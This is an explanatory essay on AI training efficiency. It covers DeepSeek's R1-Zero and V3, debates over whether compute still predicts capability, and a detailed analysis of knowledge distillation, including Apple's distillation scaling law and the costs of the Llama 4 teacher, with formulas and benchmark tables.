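R1-Zero is this side's best evidence that strong reasoning does not require a larger model. Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage, suspecting that human examples would narrow the range of approaches the model tried. It rewarded R1-Zero only for correct final answers and for setting out its working in the required format.

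As training went on, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Its accuracy on the hardest level of MATH problems rose from about 55 to 90 percent. Part of this improvement came from more computation per question. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training, the answers got much longer and scores rose sharply.

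DeepSeek then collected R1-Zero's correct answers, had V3 and human annotators make them more readable, and fine-tuned V3's base model on them as the first step in training R1. R1's first reasoning examples therefore came from a model of its own size. The finished R1 even scored lower than R1-Zero on some difficult tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8 percent). But R1-Zero had a narrower range of skills. On a test of following instructions, it satisfied all the instructions in only 46.6 percent of prompts, compared with 83.3 percent for R1. The training method also needs answers that software can check reliably, and DeepSeek had no reliable check for tasks like writing.

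One reply, already mentioned, is that R1-Zero started from a very large pretrained model. DeepSeek's failures with smaller models support that reply. *DeepSeek-R1* describes early attempts at RL on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose answers became longer and more repetitive without improving on competition mathematics. The company saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

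Size may not be the whole explanation, though. DeepSeek later applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and reached 22.3 percent on the 2024 competition. Alibaba's fine-tuned version had scored 7.9 percent. Specialised pretraining can apparently make up for some of a model's lack of size, although the result is still far below R1-Zero's 77.9 percent.

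Another reply is that V3 may have learned from other companies' models without DeepSeek arranging it. DeepSeek trained the base model on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but it acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 could have learned from these, including how to work through mathematics problems. It is much less likely to have copied o1's style of reasoning, since DeepSeek puts V3's knowledge cutoff at July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. Qwen2-Math also came out before o1. R1-Zero most plausibly built on many kinds of worked solutions, some written by other models, and developed its long, self-correcting answers through RL.

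### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese labs have more reason than American ones to look for methods that need less computation. In a report for Fortune, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) presents this as an explanation for how Chinese models came to rival American ones.

One of the analysts she interviewed, Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group, said that Chinese labs had found algorithms that cut attention calculations by an order of magnitude by concentrating on the most relevant tokens. V3's latent attention shrinks the memory for each earlier token but still compares every new token with all of them, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 100,000 tokens, for example, has about 5 billion pairs to compare. If the model selects at most 5,000 earlier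 tokens for each new one, about 500 million remain. Burke thought that having less compute had led these labs to find the method "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique", as American labs did at first.

V3 fits this account fairly well. To cope with the H800's slower links, DeepSeek put a lot of work into moving data and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. Zhao and colleagues argue that designing a model around its hardware like this helps smaller teams compete with larger ones.

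But a shortage of chips is neither necessary nor sufficient for such ideas. Researchers at Google, which has never been short of compute, developed mixture-of-experts language models years before V3, and DeepSeek credits an earlier paper by Gloeckle and colleagues for multi-token prediction. Many other labs with few chips have produced nothing comparable to V3. Scarcity is probably a better explanation for DeepSeek's effort to combine and refine these methods than for their origin.

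American security agencies offer another explanation. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of large-scale training on the outputs of American models. They claimed that this had allowed DeepSeek to understate V3's cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Both explanations can be true. Copied answers could have improved DeepSeek's data, but they would not explain the tenfold difference in operations per token between V3 and Llama, which comes from the networks' design.

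### Methods that others can copy

DeepSeek published its methods and released its models' weights, so others could save compute without repeating the research. In February 2025, a month after R1's release, *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) presented a way to add latent attention to models built without it. GRPO has also spread beyond DeepSeek. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, uses it to study how question difficulty affects RL.

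Other developers have built directly on DeepSeek's models. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes a quick way to make new variants from the published weights, without the cost of training a model of that size from scratch. Running the models has become cheaper too. According to Zhao and colleagues, the full V3 can run at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000.

This lets efficiency gains accumulate across the field, and a lab that starts late can begin with methods that took others years to develop. Large labs benefit too, so the argument for needing less scale is strongest where users want a fixed level of ability. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled around 75 percent of the engineering tasks his company tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American models. He added that the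 leading American models were still better at the most complex tasks.

### The strong claim and the moderate one

The efficiency case has a moderate version and a strong one, which holds that scale no longer matters. People often use evidence for the moderate version to support the strong one. Patel and colleagues attributed the strong view to the market in January 2025, and ITPro came close to it that September. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* leans the same way, but it argues that returns diminish over time, not that compute has already stopped helping.

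DeepSeek's own engineers do not hold the strong claim. Zhao and colleagues write that increasing model size, data and compute brings substantial improvements. DeepSeek used its efficient methods to make a larger model affordable. V3 uses 1.6 times as many operations per token as V2 and has nearly three times as many total parameters. DeepSeek attributes V3's higher scores partly to this increase and to training on more tokens, and partly to a better design and better data.

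The moderate claim is that the size of a single training run no longer predicts how capable a model will be. Its most prominent supporter is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, he wrote on 4 December 2026 that compute was a less accurate guide to frontier progress than people expected, and that much of the recent gain had come from better algorithms. He disclosed that most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), summarised his point: better training methods let models become more capable with the same compute or less.

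McCandlish has an interest in presenting Anthropic as efficient, and he said he believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors, although he could not see their figures. But in the same post, he argued that regulators who look only at runs above 10^26 FLOP could miss capable systems, and he recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

The claim also matters for international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that many proposed treaties depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and that this monitoring would offer less protection if dangerous models needed only modest clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's largest could still have needed more compute.

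How far the moderate claim holds depends on which models are compared. The size of a training run can be a poor guide to capability across labs or years, as Llama 3.1 405B and V3 show, but scaling laws still make it a useful guide within one lab when the methods and data are the same. McCandlish's statement that compute predicts progress less accurately than people assume is easier to defend than the claim that compute no longer predicts capability at all.

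He also expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs grow little. But he calls compute an important foundation of that research, and DeepSeek's work illustrates why. Its V3 report describes three comparisons, each on a small and a large model: 8-bit against 16-bit arithmetic, training with and without multi-token prediction, and two ways of balancing load across the experts. By the 6ND rule, those twelve runs would have taken about 6 × 10^23 FLOP if DeepSeek ran each one separately. That is nearly a fifth of V3's training compute, and the $5.576 million figure excludes it.

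## What a student model gains from a larger teacher

The argument that cheap models depend on expensive ones assumes that a student learns more from a teacher than it would alone, and that more training compute makes a better teacher. Experiments offer evidence on both, but the results also depend on whether the teacher supplies finished text or something more detailed.

### Three forms of distillation

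The oldest form matches the teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The 2015 Google paper on distillation first divided the scores by a number called the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature and p_i is the resulting probability. At T = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature makes them more even, so that less likely tokens count for more. Training then reduces the difference between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q:

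loss = T² × Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The factor T² makes up for the weaker corrections that a high temperature produces. Suppose a text begins "She poured a cup of" and only three words can follow. The teacher scores them 4, 3 and 0, and the student scores them 2, 0 and 0.

| Next word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 72% | 57% | 58% |
| coffee | 27% | 35% | 21% |
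| soup | 1% | 8% | 21% |

The student's probability for tea is almost right, but it rates coffee and soup as equally likely, so its loss is 4 × 0.093 = 0.37. Training on an ordinary sentence ending in "tea" would not teach the student whether coffee is more likely than soup. The teacher's probabilities show how likely the alternatives are at every position.

A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student to predict them token by token. DeepSeek distilled R1 this way. With enough samples the target is the same, since this teacher would write "tea" about 72 times in 100 and "coffee" about 27 times. *On-Policy Distillation*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the main drawback, which is that the student practises only on the kind of text the teacher writes. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has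 had no practice in recovering, and the errors can build up.

On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write the answers. The teacher then grades each token:

reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic and overlooked that they melt. The teacher's grades penalised the words that began each mistaken line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed from the reasoning before it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually gives one score for a whole answer, which does not show where the mistake was.

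The three forms require different access to the teacher.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | The model's full output, usually by running it oneself |
| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher | Text | Ordinary use of the model |
| On-policy distillation | The student | Probability of each token the student wrote | A service that returns these probabilities, or the model itself |

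A company that sells access to a model can therefore prevent the first and third methods by hiding the model's probabilities, but preventing the second would require restricting the text customers receive.

### How Alibaba and DeepSeek use it

Alibaba combined these methods in its *Qwen3* models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the two flagship models, with 235 billion and 32 billion parameters, went through the full four-stage procedure after pretraining, which included fine-tuning on worked reasoning and two rounds of RL. Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, learned from the flagships instead. They first trained on text from teacher models, some with long reasoning and some without. Then they wrote their own answers and were trained to match a flagship's token probabilities more closely.

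Alibaba reports that this took a tenth of the GPU-hours of the four-stage procedure and gave better results. It compared the two approaches on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on teachers' text and scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, the 30-question American mathematics competition on which DeepSeek tested R1-Zero. RL raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800 GPU-hours, not counting those used to train the teacher.

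Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with its own software. On-policy distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 60 to 70 percent on the same test in about 150 steps. The company estimated that reaching 70 percent by training on more teacher-written text would have taken 9 times as much compute if the text already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher still had to generate it. These ratios are less certain than the score because the company extrapolated how much compute the alternative would need.

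DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation for a different purpose, to combine several models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, each by fine-tuning and then RL. More than ten of them then taught a single student:

loss = Σ_i w_i × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the sum from the temperature example with the student and teacher swapped, so the student's probabilities provide the weights. The number w_i sets how much specialist i counts. On a mathematics problem, the student learns mainly from the mathematics specialist.

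DeepSeek compares the probabilities of all roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, because grading only the token the student wrote gave noisy corrections and often made training unstable. This distillation stage replaced the one in which the previous model learned all the skills together by RL. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as other models that merge specialists in similar ways. In these cases the teachers are useful because of their specialised training, whether or not they are larger than the student.

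### The R1 experiment

*DeepSeek-R1* contains the best-known test of whether a student model needs a teacher. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, directly by RL on mathematics, programming and science problems. It distilled R1 into another copy by fine-tuning it on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any RL. The distilled copy scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 percent for the RL copy.

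| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| 32B, RL without a teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

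The distilled 14B model beat the 32B model trained by RL on all four tests, so here a good teacher made more difference than doubling the student's size. The result also shows that a 32B network can hold most of R1's skill in mathematics, though DeepSeek's RL did not train it to that level.

The 32B model's RL run lasted about as many steps as R1-Zero's, and the model wrote over 5 million answers. The distilled copy went through its 800,000 examples two or three times. Still, DeepSeek did not give the two methods equal compute, and a longer or better RL run might have narrowed the gap. The RL run limited answers to 32,768 tokens, half the limit R1-Zero had when its scores jumped late in training. On the other hand, DeepSeek did not apply RL to the distilled models, though it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

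The experiment also lacks a control with a different teacher, so it shows that learning from R1 beat this RL run, but not how much of the benefit came from R1's size.

### Mistral's different result

The French company Mistral ran a similar comparison a few months later and found almost no difference on AIME between distillation and RL alone. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the company trained a medium-sized model by RL alone, then used it to teach one with 24 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 65.4 percent on AIME after training on the teacher's text, 65.8 percent after RL alone and 70.7 percent after both. RL alone did better than distillation on GPQA Diamond (68.8 against 63.4 percent) but worse on LiveCodeBench (46.4 against 52.2 percent).

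Mistral credited its RL method, but its starting model may have helped too. In a related experiment, Mistral's 24B starting checkpoint already scored 32.2 percent on AIME, so RL had many correct answers to reinforce. Mistral's teacher, at 73.6 percent, was also weaker than R1, so the student had less to gain by imitating it.

*Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites both experiments as evidence that distillation is necessary for strong small models. It reports that distillation leads by an average of 13.1 points in DeepSeek's tests and 1.8 points in Mistral's. However, the Mistral average includes scores from majority votes over 64 answers, while the DeepSeek average excludes them. Without those scores, distillation leads by only 0.4 points in Mistral's tests, which is weak evidence that it is necessary.

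In Mistral's results, using a teacher before RL improved scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench but not on GPQA Diamond, where the combined method scored 68.2 percent. The 25.6-point gap in DeepSeek's AIME comparison is therefore a poor estimate of how much teachers help in general.

### What smaller students lose

DeepSeek's 14B student scores nearly as well as its 32B student. AIME scores fall steeply below that size, by 14 points from 14B to 7B and another 27 from 7B to 1.5B. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four possible answers, the smallest student scores 33.8 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

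The students differ in their starting models as well as in size. The 7B and 1.5B students started from models that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, while the larger two started from general models. General models of 7B and 1.5B might have done worse on AIME. The starting model matters in larger students too. A 70-billion-parameter student based on Meta's Llama scored 70.0 percent on AIME, slightly below the 32B Qwen student.

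Some of what the smaller student loses is reliability. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME question, the 7B student scored 83.3 percent, the same as the 32B student. The smaller model could often reach the right answer but did so less consistently, so a user would have to pay for many attempts at each question to get that accuracy.

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI compared R1's students with other models and found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. A likely reason is that a student can learn general ways of solving competition problems from 800,000 worked solutions, while graduate-level science also requires facts that the solutions do not contain. MATH is also close to its ceiling, since even the 7B student scored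 within 5 points of R1.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation yields severalfold savings across a broad range of tasks, but the evidence is indirect. Olmo 3, an openly developed model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

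Factual knowledge is especially hard to fit into a small model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall. The base models in *DeepSeek-V4* show the effect of size more directly, although neither is a distilled student. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash has 284 billion, and DeepSeek trained both on a similar amount of text. Pro scored 64.5 percent on MATH and Flash scored 57.4 percent. The gap was wider on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, where Pro scored 55.2 percent and Flash scored 30.1 percent.

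Recall depends on more than size, since Flash slightly beat DeepSeek's previous 671-billion-parameter model on the same test. Better training data or design can evidently make up for some lost capacity. But on-policy distillation is a poor way to add missing facts, because the teacher grades only the student's own output, and a student will rarely produce a fact that was not in its training data. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trains students on the relevant material first.

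### When a stronger teacher is worse

A very small student can learn less from a strong teacher than from a weak one. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. In one comparison, the solutions came from either a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model or a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

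| Student's parameters | With the 72B teacher | With the 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The differences at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters are too small to mean much. Two of the tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so one extra correct answer on either moves the average by at least half a point. The pattern is clearer for the smallest and largest models, and a comparison of training on long and short solutions shows a similar pattern. The smallest model scored 14.8 after training on long solutions and 19.5 after training on short ones, whereas the 32B model scored 73.0 and 59.3 respectively.

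Li and colleagues attribute this to small models' limited capacity and limited knowledge of the subject. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had less trouble learning from the large teacher than a general model of the same size. Mixing solutions from large and small teachers partly remedied the problem. When a fifth of the solutions came from the large teacher and the rest from the small one, the 3B student averaged 45.8, about 6 points more than with either teacher alone.

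A mismatch in style can also be a problem for larger students. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), training on text from OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS raised an 8B student's score on one programming test from 17.6 to 24.2 percent. DeepSeek had distilled that student from R1. The same kind of text did not help Qwen3-8B, which was already better trained. The paper's explanation is that a well-trained model forgets more when it learns from text unlike its own. Having the teacher and student write the training text together worked better.

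These results limit but do not overturn the claim that a better teacher always makes a better student. Most of the failures involve very small students or teachers whose text is very different from what the student would write, and developers can reduce both problems by choosing the examples carefully.

### Can the student pass its teacher?

Training a student model only to imitate its teacher does not push it to surpass the teacher. Once the two models' probabilities match, the loss is zero and training stops changing the student. To improve further, the student needs information that the teacher did not supply, such as whether an answer is right.

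A student may outperform its teacher if it trains only on the teacher's correct solutions. For example, if a teacher solves a hard problem in only 4 out of 10 attempts, a student trained on those 4 alone may learn to solve such problems more often. Mistral selected correct solutions from its teacher's RL training. Alibaba also removed answers that were repetitive or seemed to reach the right result by guesswork. Both companies combined filtering with other changes, so their results do not show how much filtering contributed.

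The evidence that further RL helps a student is clearer. Nvidia reports in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) that fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning brought its largest model close to R1, and that RL then took it past R1 on GPQA. After RL, Mistral's 24B student scored 95.9 percent on MATH-500, above its larger teacher's 94.3 percent, but it still trailed the teacher on AIME and GPQA Diamond.

More recent methods combine a teacher's detailed grades with a check on the final answer. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) found that on-policy distillation improved students quickly and then stalled, while RL improved them slowly. Adding the two signals together brought no clear benefit. Combining them worked better when the RL signal determined whether an answer got credit and the teacher's grades determined which tokens got it. On LiveCodeBench, this raised a 4B student's score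 from 44.5 to 56.0 percent, about 3 points more than either method alone.

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that an 8B student outperformed its teacher after training with a modified form of on-policy distillation. The student averaged 76.1 percent on six tests and the teacher 73.8 percent, while ordinary on-policy distillation left the student below the teacher. The teacher, a mixture of experts, had more parameters in total (30 billion) but used only 3 billion for each token, fewer than the student's 8 billion.

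### Does a better teacher have to be larger?

Whether R1 is larger than its 32B student also depends on the measure. R1 has far more parameters in total but uses only slightly more for each token. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, pretraining the 32B model would then have taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly as much as pretraining V3, R1's base model. The teacher and student in the most famous case of a large model teaching a small one therefore had similar training compute, so the case cannot show that more compute makes a better teacher.

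A capable teacher can be smaller than its student. Alibaba took the first reasoning examples for its Qwen3 flagships from QwQ-32B, an earlier model that scored 79.5 percent on AIME 2024. RL later raised the 235-billion-parameter flagship's score to 85.1 percent. Thinking Machines Lab planned to use the 32B Qwen3 model as a teacher but switched to the 8B one because it worked slightly better. Alibaba had distilled that 8B model from its flagships, so a small teacher may pass on what it learned from a larger one.

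*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that on-policy distillation works when the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's training has not already covered. A higher score alone was not enough. In one test, a 1.5B and a 7B teacher from the same family gave the student almost the same outputs to learn from, so the larger one added little.

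The comparison by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing the value of a teacher's size, because it holds the student and the problems constant. Every Qwen student with at least 7 billion parameters scored 3 to 7 points higher with the 72B teacher than with the 3B teacher, but the 72B teacher took about 24 times as much compute per token to run. With the same compute, the 3B teacher could have written far more solutions, and a developer could have kept the best. The experiment therefore shows that the larger teacher was better per problem, but does not show that it was better per unit of compute.

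Models trained with more compute thus plausibly make better teachers for students of about 7 billion parameters and up, but this is not a general rule. A teacher needs to have a skill the student lacks and produce outputs the student can learn from. Training with more compute can produce such a teacher, and so can specialised RL.

Size may matter more when a model has to learn a skill without a stronger teacher. After a similar number of RL steps, R1-Zero scored far higher on AIME than the much smaller 32B Qwen model. Differences in pretraining data and answer length may explain some of the gap. But if size explains much of it, a developer may need a large model to discover a way of reasoning, even though a much smaller one can learn it afterwards.

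## When training a large teacher pays for itself

The low training cost of a student model does not include the cost of its teacher. Leaving that out is fair if the lab would have built the teacher anyway, but if it trained the teacher only to produce the student, distillation may have cost more than training the student without a teacher. A group at Apple worked out when distillation is the better choice, and its formulas also help in judging the teachers that labs have disclosed.

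### Apple's distillation scaling law

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a student model's pretraining loss from its size, the amount of text it trains on and its teacher. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students were trained only to match their teacher's next-token probabilities, and on different text than their teachers were.

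To separate the teacher's effect from the student's, the researchers varied one model at a time. They first used six teachers, with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, to train students of many sizes at four compute budgets. Then they kept four students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training text. A third set of runs paired ten teachers with students of five sizes.

The teacher's size and training text turned out to matter only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher with a long training run is therefore as useful as a large one with a short run, provided that both predict text equally well. In slightly simplified notation, the law is

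L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (r × L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the student's parameter count, D_S is the number of tokens it is trained on, and L₀ is the loss it would reach by ordinary training on that many tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

The bracket in the first line has the same form as the Chinchilla formula and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. With unlimited size and text, the student would be exactly as good as its teacher. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher improves. At first the fall in the teacher's loss, L_T, outweighs the growth in g, so a better teacher produces a better student. Beyond a certain point the growth in g is the larger effect, and improving the teacher further makes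 the student worse. The law predicted losses to within about 1 percent, including those of models stronger than the ones used to fit it.

### Who pays for the teacher

The total compute has three parts:

compute ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

The first part is the compute for training the student. The second is for running the teacher over the student's text to get the teacher's probabilities, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token because the teacher only makes predictions. The third is for training the teacher on D_T tokens. Apple's version also counts the work done by attention. Dividing the second part by the first gives N_T / 3N_S, so a teacher more than three times the student's size takes more compute to run than the student takes to train.

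Suppose a teacher with 7 billion parameters was trained on 140 billion tokens and is used to train a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues distinguish four cases by which compute the lab has to count.

| Situation | Costs counted | Compute (10^21 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher exists and the lab has stored its outputs | Student's training | 0.6 |
| The teacher exists but the lab must run it | Student's training, running the teacher | 2.0 |
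| The lab trains a teacher and reuses its outputs for many students | Student's training, teacher's training | 6.5 |
| The lab trains a teacher for one student | All three | 7.9 |

In the first case, distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute or text. With enough text, ordinary training brings a model to the best loss possible for its size, while a distilled student reaches that loss only with the ideal teacher. Larger students benefit from a teacher up to a higher compute or text budget.

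In the last case, ordinary training works better. The 7.9 × 10^21 FLOP in the example could train the same student on 1.3 trillion tokens without a teacher, instead of 100 billion with one. Busbridge and colleagues report in their preprint that a student whose compute budget includes the teacher's training always ends up with a higher loss than a model trained the ordinary way. In the published version's abstract, they are slightly more cautious and call ordinary training "generally preferable" for one student and a new teacher.

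A lab that has to pay to train and run the teacher should also choose a modest one. In Apple's calculations, the best teacher size rises until it is slightly larger than the student, then levels off because running a bigger teacher over so much text costs too much. By these calculations, a lab has no economic reason to build a frontier-sized teacher for one small student.

### How far the result reaches

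Even if Apple had trained its largest model on its largest amount of text, the run would have taken 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1 percent of V3's training compute. The paper's advice for budgets of 10^25 FLOP is therefore an extrapolation. Apple also measured how well models predict web text, not how well they reason or program, and it did not test training on a teacher's written solutions. The alternative to that kind of training is reinforcement learning (RL), and nobody has shown that RL would always catch up in the same way.

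The second finding probably extends to larger models, though, because pretraining directly minimises the loss on real text. Training a teacher and then copying it is a less direct way to do this, so it is unlikely to reach a lower loss with the same compute.

That reasoning assumes that a lab with more compute can also train on more text. Apple's models trained mostly on fresh text, but a lab that has used up its best text cannot simply train its student for longer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes distillation as a way to get more signal out of a fixed corpus. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies the extreme case of limited text and unlimited compute. It reports that even self-distillation, where a model learns from text written by a model like itself, can improve on well-tuned ordinary training. A shortage of text could therefore justify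 training a teacher for a single student, although the teacher need not be large. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a result by Lu and Liu that small or undertrained teachers improved larger students in pretraining, while the gains from stronger teachers levelled off or reversed.

### The break-even number

Whether a teacher pays for itself comes down to a short formula. Let T be the cost of training the teacher, d the cost of training a model directly, and s the cost of training an equally good model by distillation, including the cost of running the teacher. Each student saves d − s, so distillation pays once the number of students exceeds

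T / (d − s)

In a hypothetical case, training the teacher costs $100 million, and each student costs $12 million to train directly or $4 million to distill. Distillation saves $8 million per student, so the lab needs 13 students to recover the teacher's cost. With only five, it saves $40 million on the students but loses $60 million overall. Past Apple's crossover, direct training costs no more than distillation, so no number of students would recover the teacher's cost.

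Fewer students are needed if the teacher has other uses. Suppose it also brings in $70 million from paying customers after running costs. The students then have to recover only $30 million, so four are enough.

By Alibaba's figures for Qwen3, distilling the 8-billion-parameter model took about 16,000 fewer GPU-hours than training it with RL. If a lab used V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours to train a teacher only for distillation, it would need 173 such students to save as much compute as the teacher took. The true number is somewhat lower, because the distilled model was also better than the RL one. But Alibaba had only six smaller models to distil, and it also released the flagships as models in their own right.

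### What the data costs once a teacher exists

With the teacher's training already paid for, its written answers are very cheap. Epoch AI puts the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for R1's students at around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so writing them takes about

2 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP

That is 0.009 percent of V3's training compute. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on this text for two or three passes takes five to eight times as much compute, so the two steps together use less than a thousandth of what V3's training used.

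The estimate leaves out answers that DeepSeek generated and discarded. If DeepSeek kept one answer in ten, generating them all would have taken 0.09 percent of V3's training compute, and if it kept one in a hundred, 0.9 percent. The estimate also doesn't account for chips being used much less fully when they generate text token by token than during training. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU-hours to create R1's fine-tuning data, or 0.18 percent of the hours used for V3. That is twenty times the share calculated from FLOP alone, and discarded answers and idle hardware could plausibly account for the difference. Either way, creating the data took very little compute compared with training the teacher.

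It is also small next to the 32-billion-parameter student's own pretraining, which had taken about as much compute as V3's.

Generating a teacher's written answers takes little compute, partly because so few are needed. V3 was pretrained on 3,700 times as many tokens as R1's students were fine-tuned on. A lab that wants a teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining has to run the teacher over trillions of tokens.

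### Teachers that labs have disclosed

Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest documented case of a large model built to teach smaller ones. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two models, Scout and Maverick, that each use 17 billion parameters per token. It credited their quality to distillation from a larger model, Behemoth, which uses 288 billion of its nearly two trillion parameters per token. Meta said distillation brought Maverick "substantial quality improvements" but did not compare it with a copy trained without distillation.

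*Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, a forum post, estimates Behemoth's training compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the 6ND rule for 30 trillion tokens. The newsletter Interconnects gives about 22 trillion training tokens for Maverick and 40 trillion for Scout. By the same rule, Maverick took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP and Scout 4.1 × 10^24, so Behemoth, the teacher, took about eight times as much compute as the two students combined.

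Running Behemoth separately over Maverick's text would have added 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the compute used to train Maverick itself. Meta avoided most of this by codistillation, in which the student learns while the teacher is still training. Behemoth already had to predict each token to learn from it, so Meta could reuse those predictions as Maverick's targets. Meta ran the teacher separately only on text it had added for the student. The drawback is that Maverick learned from an unfinished model, and Behemoth was still in training when Meta released its students.

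As a teacher alone, Behemoth probably took more compute than it saved. To break even, it would have had to produce two students, Scout and Maverick, with about a ninth of the compute needed to train equally good models the ordinary way. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces compute only severalfold across a broad range of tasks. Meta had wanted Behemoth to be more than a teacher, since the company previewed it as one of the most capable models in the world. But Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a page on his personal site, that Meta dropped Behemoth before release because it performed poorly. If so, the only return on the compute used to train it was the saving on the two students.

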